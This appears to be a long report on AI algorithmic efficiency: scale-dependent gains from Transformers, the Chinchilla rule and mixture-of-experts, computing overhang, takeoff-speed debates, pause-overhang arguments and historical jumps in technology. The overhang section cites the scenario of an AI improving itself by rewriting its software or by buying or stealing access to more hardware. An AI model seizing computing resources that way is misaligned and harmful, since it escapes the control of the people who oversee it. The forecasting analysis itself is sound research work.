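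Although reaching an old score has become cheaper, the cost of running the best model on each benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, as models grew and reasoned for longer. On GPQA, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per test.

Byrnes proposes that distillation is the main cause of the threefold saving. Each time a company trains a better large model, it can use that model to train a better small one, which then reaches scores that used to require a large model. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as algorithmic progress and do not measure its share. They found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest, and they suggest distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as possible reasons.

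If Byrnes is right, much of the reduction in inference compute depends on companies continuing to train better large models. A new distillation method could still cause a large, sudden drop in the computing needed for existing abilities, which would let a company run many more copies of a model on the same chips.

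## Does algorithmic progress come in a few large steps?

Two changes probably account for most of the pre-training efficiency that language models gained between 2012 and 2023. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer in 2017. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Both save more compute as training runs grow, so much of the benefit came from scaling up methods that researchers had already found.

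The main evidence is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach and colleagues looked for individual improvements that could together explain the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues had estimated over those years. The improvements they found in their first experiments explained far less than that.

### Removing one improvement at a time

The team began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model and leave the rest unchanged. The baseline was a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. For each change, the team measured how much more compute the altered model needed to match the baseline's loss, which indicates how badly a model predicts unseen text.

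| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent for adjusting the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two functions applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

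None of these changes doubled efficiency, and their gains did not multiply. The team built a "retro" Transformer with four components reverted to older versions. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. From an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the gains would multiply to 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

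Removing one component from a modern network may hurt performance more than adding it originally helped, so adding up gains from separate papers can exaggerate total progress. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T because the rest of the car was designed for a different engine.

The total efficiency gain at this scale came to about 76-fold, even with generous allowances from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens. That is too small to explain Ho and colleagues' figure, which is roughly 290 times larger.

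### The Transformer's growing advantage

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A Transformer uses attention instead, so in training it can process all the tokens of a text at once.

The team trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a better loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The retro and modern Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the smaller changes between them gave roughly the same gain at every size.

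The growing advantage follows from the shape of the curves. Loss has a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and the team put it at 1.9. Above the floor, loss falls as a power of compute:

old method: loss above floor = a₁ × C₁^(−α₁)

new method: loss above floor = a₂ × C₂^(−α₂)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the compute each method uses, and a larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal and solving for C₂ gives the compute the new method needs to match the old one:

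C₂ = (a₂ ÷ a₁)^(1/α₂) × C₁^(α₁/α₂)

Dividing C₁ by C₂ gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = (a₁ ÷ a₂)^(1/α₂) × C₁^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C₁ is zero and the gain is constant. If the new method has the larger exponent, the improvement is scale-dependent, meaning the gain grows with compute.

The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the gain grows as C₁ to the power 1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093, or 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9. Starting from an eightfold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP, this gives:

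| LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Gain | Transformer's compute for the same loss (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 8 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁸ | 29 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10²⁰ | 105 | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10²² | 381 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The first two rows agree with the measured gains, and the other two are extrapolations. The gain looks larger to a company that already trains Transformers and wants to know how much compute an LSTM would need to match its own run. The gain grows with the Transformer's compute, C₂, as C₂^(α₂/α₁ − 1), or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in C₂.

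*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separately estimates a similar advantage for the Transformer, using translation results from the paper that introduced it. The best earlier English-to-French model took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, about 23 times less. A larger Transformer performed about as well as a group of older models that had used 52 times as much compute. The estimate of 20 to 50 times is rough because these systems differed in many ways besides their basic design.

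### The Chinchilla rule

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into model size. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would use 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Developers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model that demonstrated it. Kaplan's team got a different result partly because they experimented on small models and didn't count all the parameters.

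The gain from switching from Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for this gain by assuming that Hoffmann's scaling law is exactly right. Under the formula, there is almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a 3.4-fold gain at 10²² and about an 18-fold gain at 10²⁴. Unlike the Transformer, the new rule did not simply change an exponent. The two rules happen to recommend similar models in the range that Kaplan's team studied, and they diverge beyond it.

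*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that nobody corrected the mistake sooner because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

### Where the 88% comes from

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a notable 2023 model used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule gives a 352-fold gain in their reconstruction. The Chinchilla rule multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold.

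These factors multiply, so the team compared their logarithms. The natural logarithm is 7.2 for the two large changes combined (352 × 3.7) and 8.1 for the total gain (3,360), so the two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The Transformer alone accounts for 72%.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same list of improvements might raise efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would imply over ten years. A university group with a few chips has therefore gained far less from new algorithms than a company with a large cluster.

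The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Better data, missing improvements or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of more than 20,000, and articles about the paper still quote that figure.

### When one discovery looks like steady progress

Suppose a company switches from LSTMs to Transformers once, then changes nothing except its compute, which grows tenfold every two years. Its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM rises 2.4-fold every two years, or 56% a year, according to the fitted curves. After six years, a researcher who compares the company's newest model with an LSTM will record a further 15-fold improvement in algorithms, although nobody has improved the algorithm since the switch. Steven Byrnes describes this as "milking ever more advantage" from a single switch.

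The measured rate of progress depends on which method researchers use as their reference. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with ever more compute. These models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary "dense" Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at a factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero. Rapid progress relative to an LSTM therefore doesn't guarantee any progress relative to the methods that companies use now.

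Most published estimates of software progress ignore this effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, assumes in its main estimate that better software reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. The paper notes that software might instead have increased how much ability each increase in compute adds, which would make the savings larger for larger runs, but it leaves the question to future work.

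### Weaknesses of the reconstruction

The largest Transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had 29 million parameters, about 14,000 times fewer than Llama 3 405B. Training the smaller model took around 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, based on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. The conclusions about 2023 therefore depend on extrapolating the curves by nearly five orders of magnitude.

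Small errors in the exponents grow greatly over that distance. When the team widened or narrowed the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25%, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the finding that a few changes dominate is more robust than the figure of 3,360.

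Another uncertainty is whether the LSTM was as good as it could have been. The team tuned it carefully and found that one layer worked better than two, but they acknowledge that more tuning at every size might have improved its exponent. They deliberately chose a plain design from before the Transformer. Later recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, do much better. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared a modernised LSTM, called xLSTM, with dense Transformers in 672 training runs of up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute across almost five orders of magnitude, which shows that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTMs of 2017 doesn't extend to every recurrent network. However, the Transformers in the comparison used the Llama 2 design of 2023, so the result doesn't show that xLSTM would beat the best current ones.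 Several of the researchers also work for NXAI, a company connected with xLSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which may matter more than all the small changes to model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of publicly known recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Improving both gave about a 15-fold gain, far below the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied.

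Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to capture gains that appear only at large scale. Better data may also help large models less, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier collection. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), one paper on filtering found that with enough compute, not filtering at all works best.

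The reconstruction also leaves out post-training. Forethought expects the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models to depend strongly on scale, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before training can reward its successes. Small models also seem to stop improving sooner. But Forethought calls the evidence inconclusive, and nobody has published a curve relating the gain from this training to compute.

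### Mixture-of-experts and other methods

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts designs save a constant factor of 2. Several larger studies find that the saving is bigger and grows with compute.

In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) trained more than 100 models and fitted a scaling law. The law implies that a well-designed fine-grained mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense Transformer trained with 20 times as much compute, and that the gain exceeds 40-fold above 10²⁵ FLOP. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) also found that compute savings grow with the training budget and the number of experts.

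In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and predicted a more than sevenfold efficiency gain at 10²² FLOP. They then tested the prediction on a larger model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters after both had trained on a trillion tokens. This is stronger evidence than a fitted curve alone because the team checked the forecast outside the range of their original experiments.

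The size of the gain varies between studies and depends on the design and on how well researchers tune the dense model. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage disappears in large models. Krajewski and colleagues attribute that result to training every model on the same amount of text. Mixture-of-experts models need more text than dense ones to reach their best performance, so a fixed amount limited the large ones.

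If the gain from mixture-of-experts designs does grow from 20-fold to 40-fold over five orders of magnitude of compute, it rises by only about 15% for each tenfold increase, while the Transformer's gain over the LSTM rises 2.4-fold. Mixture-of-experts designs would then count as scale-dependent improvements, which would raise the share of such improvements above 88%.

Some efficiency gains shrink as models grow. New optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training, are often claimed to train models up to twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. The best rivals were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Many of the larger claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned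 AdamW. Changing one setting in a common AdamW recipe could double its speed.

Training length can affect an optimizer's advantage differently than model size does. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), two of the same optimizers, Muon and SOAP, kept a roughly constant advantage of 1.3 to 1.7 times over AdamW as models of a given size trained on more text. ADANA was behind both in shorter runs but caught up with Muon in longer ones. A test at one scale is therefore a poor guide to how much an improvement helps at other scales.

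### Early and late discoveries

A scale-dependent method can look unimpressive when researchers first find it. Sanderson and colleagues tested several methods on two small models trained with nanoGPT, an open-source program for training language models. The methods they expected to work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. The methods they expected to need a lot of compute made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline in the larger one. A company that screens ideas with small experiments might discard such a method.

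If the company keeps the method, the benefit of even a major discovery arrives gradually, because each larger training run gains a little more over the old approach. The Chinchilla rule would have given almost no benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the benefit grew only as fast as developers could acquire more compute. Because such a gain depends on hardware growth, it would stop rising if training runs stopped growing.

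A late discovery could cause a much larger jump. Suppose nobody had invented the Transformer before 2023, and companies had scaled up LSTMs in the meantime. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction implies that switching at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would have multiplied effective compute by 352, equal to 5.3 years of progress at threefold a year. A company could have got that whole gain in its next training run. In the smallest comparison, the same discovery multiplied effective compute by 7.9, equal to 1.9 years of progress.

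Forethought makes the general point that a method worth a factor of 3 today might be worth a factor of 100 if someone finds it after years of growth in compute. But it also says such long delays are unlikely, because the advantage becomes easier to notice as it grows. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer with a tenth of the normal gain would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. Larger budgets also let researchers run the experiments that reveal the advantage.

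The history of the Chinchilla rule fits this argument. Hoffmann and colleagues found the rule soon after it began to matter, and by 2023 it increased effective compute only 3.7-fold for a typical notable model, equal to 1.2 years on the same trend. A late jump would be larger if more compute did not make the underlying idea easier to find, or if the method did not help below some very large scale.

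Researchers are also bad at predicting which ideas will improve with scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones. If researchers made the opposite error and dismissed ideas that look bad in small tests but work in large ones, valuable methods would remain undiscovered or unused until someone tried them at full size.

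One commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a LessWrong post about the paper, argued that software alone is unlikely to produce rapid progress, because the gains from the two large changes depended on growing compute and all the other changes have been small. Another countered that nobody knows what a third large change would do. Two such changes in about a decade are too few to show how often to expect another, or how large it would be.

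## When would an efficiency gain become a jump in capability?

A software gain produces a jump in capability if it is worth years of normal progress, takes effect much faster than that, and leads to abilities that no existing system has. Most known gains fail at least one of these tests. The main argument that a future gain could pass all three starts from computing overhang, which means that existing hardware could support much more capable AI than current software achieves.

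### The computing-overhang argument

Early forecasters such as the roboticist Hans Moravec expected that once computers as powerful as the brain were cheap, researchers would write the software for AI within a few decades. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined this argument and considered what would happen if the software took much longer.

Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk, explains the reasoning. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its developers can afford. They will have few spare machines for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for more chips. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas, and by the time they succeed, the hardware is far better than they need.

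Suppose the software for an AI arrives 20 years after hardware was good enough to run it, and the price of computing halves every two years. A budget that would have paid for one copy of the AI at the start of those 20 years would pay for 2¹⁰, or 1,024, at the end. A late discovery would therefore have more abrupt effects than an early one.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) suggest in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that such copies could quickly outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster. Salamon (2011) makes a similar point about speed. Yudkowsky (2013) adds in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that an AI could improve itself without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing access to far more of the hardware that already exists.

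The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the speed of progress as a ratio:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make a system more intelligent. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could be very low if a single key insight is missing and everything else is ready. It could also be low if a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware.

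For today's AI, the argument needs four premises:

1. Current software gets far less from the hardware than is possible.
2. One discovery, or a short burst of work, can close much of the gap.
3. The hardware is already in place and can switch to the new method at once.
4. Ability rises steeply with effective compute.

### How much more could the hardware do?

Large training runs already reach around 40% of their chips' peak speed, so better execution in the same number format can speed them up by a factor of 2.5 at most. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes guesses that this kind of work might bring a 20-fold gain over a hasty first version, and perhaps threefold once engineers have made the easy improvements. A much larger gain would have to come from more efficient algorithms, and nobody knows the limit there. The entry on computing overhang on LessWrong, an online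 forum, argues that even the human brain probably doesn't use the most efficient algorithms for AI, because it did not evolve for that purpose. This suggests that algorithms can improve, but not by how much or how hard the improvements would be to find.

One objection is that developers will use up an overhang gradually. A comment on *Superintelligence 6* asks why a project would reach human-level AI on very little hardware if more was cheap and helpful. The project would probably have bought more already. The same applies to reading the internet, which Bostrom thought a new AI might suddenly exploit. Today's language models learned from huge amounts of web text long before they reached human level at most tasks.

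Another participant replied that weaker systems might be unable to use a resource at all, just as a system that can't read gains nothing from a library. But as that participant recognised, the overhang can't explain why a system would suddenly become able to use the resource.

AI companies' spending supports the objection. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3 405B in 2024, and xAI reportedly has about 500,000 Nvidia chips. A small project might grow a thousandfold by renting more chips, but xAI would need 500 million chips to do the same, which would cost $15 trillion at $30,000 each. In Shulman and Sandberg's terms, the leading companies look much more limited by hardware than the late discoverers in the overhang scenario.

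However, even these companies have plenty of hardware for extra copies, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. At 10% utilisation, the chips that trained Llama 3 405B could generate about 2 million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 copies at 20 tokens a second each. Every large training run leaves the developer with a similar surplus, even without a new discovery. A more efficient way to run the model would multiply the number of copies.

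### Converting gains into years of progress

The second premise requires a gain that is large compared with normal progress. If effective compute in pre-training grows tenfold a year, raising utilisation from 40% to an unattainable 100% would be worth

log 2.5 ÷ log 10 = 0.40 years

or just under five months. The table compares this with some larger gains. The threefold trend is for software alone, while the tenfold trend also includes growth in hardware.

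| Gain | Factor | Years of progress at 3-fold a year | Years of progress at 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation from 40% to 100% | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AMD's MI355X | 13 | 2.3 | – |
| Switching from LSTMs to Transformers at 2023 scale | 352 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Invented example | 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

The MI355X gain has no entry in the last column because it was in inference, and the tenfold trend is for training. AMD and its collaborators achieved it in 19 days, so by this measure it was a jump of more than two years. But it caused no jump in what AI could do, because Nvidia's B200 already ran the same model well and the MI355X was still about five times slower than the B200 after the improvements.

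Suppose a company serves the model on 90 B200s and 10 MI355Xs. Before the improvements, the 10 AMD chips together did as much work as 0.15 of a B200, and afterwards they did as much as two. The company's total output rose 2%, from 90.15 to 92 B200-equivalents. A gain has to improve on the best system available to count as a jump in capability, and this one improved a chip that was far behind the B200.

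The Transformer's advantage built up over years as training runs grew. The figure of 352 is calculated as if nobody had found the architecture until 2023.

Participants in the reading group also doubted that a single missing insight would make such a difference. One commented that Bostrom's scenario is conceivable but seems to happen rarely on a large scale, and that it could apply to any technology. Yudkowsky answers a similar doubt by pointing out that every discovery is a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. He sees no reason to expect such gains to stop now. Neither argument includes a probability for a thousandfold gain in any particular year.

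### How soon each kind of gain takes effect

A company can install faster serving software within days and use the gain to run more copies of a model or let it reason for longer. Suppose the 13-fold gain had come on the best chips instead, and the company had used all of it for longer reasoning. Under *GATE*'s assumption about how far inference compute can replace training compute, this would equal a 3.6-fold to 13-fold increase in training compute. On the tenfold trend, that is about 7 to 13 months of progress within days, though only on tasks where longer reasoning helps. The company would have no extra capacity to serve more users.

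Faster execution can also shorten a training run that has already started. Llama 3 405B needed about 67 days of computing. If engineers had made the program 1.6 times faster after 30 days, the remaining 37 days of work would have taken 23, and the run would have produced the same model two weeks earlier.

Using a better training algorithm usually requires a new training run. Suppose a discovery cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold, and Meta trains a new model on the same cluster. The new model would match the old one after about a week and reach ten times its effective compute after the full 67 days. Meta would gain a year of progress in about two months, so the jump would be about ten months. Small-scale tests before the run and post-training after it would reduce the jump further.

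Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes to days. A method that needs a two-month training run is too slow for that, but it could fit his moderate scenario, which takes months or years.

Improvements in post-training can spread faster because developers can apply them to an existing model. InstructGPT's post-training used less than 2% as much compute as its original training. For Llama 3 405B, 2% of the original training compute would take about 32 hours on Meta's cluster. Current models may need much more, but companies rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training.

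The third premise also requires a new method to run well on existing chips from the start. If it needs a tenth of the operations but runs at 4% utilisation instead of 40%, it saves no time at first. The gain then arrives gradually while engineers write better kernels, as happened over several weeks on the MI355X. A method that relies on operations the chips do slowly may never deliver its full gain on that hardware.

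### How steeply does ability rise?

Ability on the general scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rises with the logarithm of training compute, by about 0.39 units for every tenfold increase. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold gain in efficiency would add about eight months of progress, and a thousandfold gain a little over two years.

Yudkowsky describes an opposing view in which this pattern makes an intelligence explosion fizzle out. If better results always require exponentially more computing, an AI that reinvests its gains soon gets very little from them. He rejects this view partly because human evolution did not seem to need exponentially larger brains. Brain size grew only about fourfold over five million years, and the mathematician John von Neumann's brain was not even twice the average size.

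This evidence supports the possibility of much better algorithms more than it supports steep returns to computing. Yudkowsky himself says that progress in both AI and human evolution has come mostly from software. He also notes that some people have brains 25% larger than others without being superintelligent, and that language and large populations account for part of humanity's advantage over chimpanzees.

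Steady progress on a general scale of capability can still produce sudden changes in what a system is useful for. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins the result, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A company might be willing to hand over the work only in the second case.

Running extra copies of an AI is a less certain route to greater ability. Sandberg explains slow software progress by arguing that 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten, because some ideas and experiments depend on earlier ones. The same bottleneck would limit what thousands of AI copies could discover in a short time. Faster thinking would help more, but more efficient software does not automatically provide it. For example, memory speed limits how fast a pair of H100s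 can generate text for one user, even if many other chips are idle.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden progress

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is the best-known critic of the view that AI will arrive in one sudden leap. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that making a slightly worse version of something is easier than making the thing itself. He therefore expects someone to build a slightly worse version of human-level AI first, which would already transform the world.

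Gradual progress in this sense can be very fast. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander reports Christiano's prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over the efficiency gain from EfficientZero, a system that had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Its average score, relative to human players, was about 2.7 times that of the best earlier method. Yudkowsky objected that scores were the wrong measure and asked how many more frames an earlier method would need to catch up. This is the idea of a compute-equivalent gain, applied to data. The writer Gwern estimated that a version of MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, would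 need about four times as many frames.

Yudkowsky at first thought a leap of this kind contradicted Christiano's view. Christiano replied that the field was already moving quickly, and guessed that earlier gains were fourfold one year and twofold the next. Those gains average 2.8-fold a year, so a fourfold gain would be worth 1.3 years of progress. Because it took a year, the jump would be only about four months ahead of the earlier trend. Christiano suspected the true gain was more than fourfold, which would make the jump larger.

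Christiano also argued that few people had tried hard to learn Atari games from so little play. DeepMind had not designed MuZero for this, and a small academic group held the record. Combining the two existing methods would have beaten the record. He expects large leaps to be rare on problems where many people are making steady progress, and he expects many people to work on any problem that is worth a lot of money.

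Yudkowsky questioned whether the decisive line of research would be so crowded, since the last step before human-level AI might come from a neglected area where a small team could overtake everyone else. Christiano agreed that his own view depends on this not happening. He expected anything close to transformative AI to attract far more work than language models did in 2021, and to be at least 1,000 times less neglected than EfficientZero's research area. A major AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded area would be evidence against his view.

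Language models have since become a huge industry, as Christiano's view would predict for such a valuable technology. An easy tenfold gain in ordinary training is therefore less likely to go unnoticed for years, though the next important method may not be a language model. Even Yudkowsky's median estimate in 2013 was that an intelligence explosion would take "much more than an improved optimizing compiler".

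### A new kind of method

Byrnes shares one of Christiano's assumptions but expects a sudden transition. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he contrasts two views of machine learning. In one, which he loosely associates with Christiano, researchers quickly get close to the most efficient way to do a particular task with the data and hardware they have. In the other, they need thousands of person-years to find a long series of improvements that together reduce the computing needed by orders of magnitude.

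Byrnes favours the first view and thinks the history of language models supports it. He estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the correction of its training settings, brought less than a tenfold gain between 2018 and early 2026. He also expects a future kind of AI to replace language models. If researchers quickly get close to the best version of a method, they could do the same with the new one, and AI could improve very fast once they have the basic idea.

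Byrnes expects this new kind of AI to need very little compute and no large dataset to train. Researchers could then run many experiments a day, and companies would already own far more hardware than they needed. This would meet the third premise much better than a new way to train language models, which would still need a long training run. But nobody has built such a system, so its low computing needs are a prediction. Byrnes calls the history of language models weak evidence either way.

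A new kind of method could also make effective compute useless as a measure. If no amount of compute would have given the old method the new ability, the compute-equivalent gain is infinite.

Even a finite gain can be misleading, because its size depends on which method is the reference. Suppose that with a new method each doubling of compute adds as much ability as a thousandfold increase does today. Four doublings would be a 16-fold increase in compute by the new method but would equal a 10¹²-fold increase by today's methods, or 12 years of progress on the trend of tenfold a year. It then makes more sense to measure the jump in ability directly. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, for example, a system 5.5 units ahead of the best existing model would be ten years ahead of the trend.

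### Would a pause create an overhang?

Some opponents of a pause in AI development argue that it would create its own overhang. If governments stopped large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, the first run after the pause could be far larger than any before it. Researchers would miss the chance to study the models in between, and that loss would matter most if safety research depends on access to powerful systems.

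A LessWrong commenter estimated that effective compute could rise about 32,000-fold after a three-year pause, with hardware improving 64-fold, algorithms improving at least as much, and companies becoming willing to spend eight times more on a run. These assumptions are generous. If hardware improved 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold, with the same rise in spending, the total would be about 600-fold. At the trend of tenfold a year, that is 2.8 years of progress, slightly less than the length of the pause. By AI Impacts' rule, catching up with an earlier trend in this way would not count as a jump, but it could still shock people who had seen no new models for three years.

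The calculation was a response to *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (RobertM, 2024), which argues that progress would not catch up so fully. A pause would reduce demand for chips, and with it investment in chip design, factories and research. Fewer people would enter the field. Much of the missed work also has to happen in sequence, so developers could not do all of it at once when the pause ended. A pause would leave less time with powerful models than no pause only if developers used up the overhang within months, or perhaps a year, which RobertM thinks is unlikely.

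Commenters objected that chips have many other uses, including video games and running existing AI models. One estimated that a pause limited to the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place, because research on smaller models would continue. RobertM's case is stronger if the pause also reduces chip production and research. Even a pause limited to the largest runs would delay some discoveries, since researchers need those runs to find or confirm methods that help only at large scale.

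Limiting chip production would reduce an overhang, while limiting only training runs would let it build up. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another guide from the reading group, Bostrom expects faster hardware progress to leave a larger overhang when machine intelligence arrives, and so to cause a faster intelligence explosion. In 2010, Sandberg considered deliberately slowing Moore's law but doubted that anyone would want to.

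## Have efficiency gains caused sudden jumps before?

The largest known jumps in AI ability each equaled between a few months and about six years of earlier progress, and only part of that came from better software. Other technologies have made far larger jumps, but none of the ten largest clear cases in the main historical study was a software improvement.

### The AI Impacts study

The research group AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. It asked on social media, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden steps. For some, the researchers found a measure with a usable history, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, which left them with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

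AI Impacts scored each new record by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it arrived. Many trends were sparse or noisy, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke with the past. AI Impacts calls the clear breaks "robust".

AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, including 39 equal to at least 100 years. Of those 39, 14 were robust, and ten events produced all 14.

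| Event | Measure | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
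| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Planes had been getting faster for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. The first plane to make the crossing was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that anyone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted the missile's jump in the same way.

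The size of a jump also depends on the measure and the shape of the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in explosive power per dollar. The *Great Eastern*'s lead falls from 400 years to between 11 and 13 if ship sizes were following an accelerating curve, which fits the navy's records better. Trends in single features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for trends in all other measures. A gain on one AI benchmark may likewise look much more sudden than a gain in general ability.

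### What the study implies about AI

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. The results therefore don't show how likely a jump is in an ordinary trend. On average, each trend had one large robust jump per thousand years, but some records cover millennia of slow progress and poor data.

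Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. This is weak evidence that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies. About 53% of all the trends had such a jump, so two trends drawn at random would both lack one about 22% of the time (0.47²).

### A modern chess program on old computers

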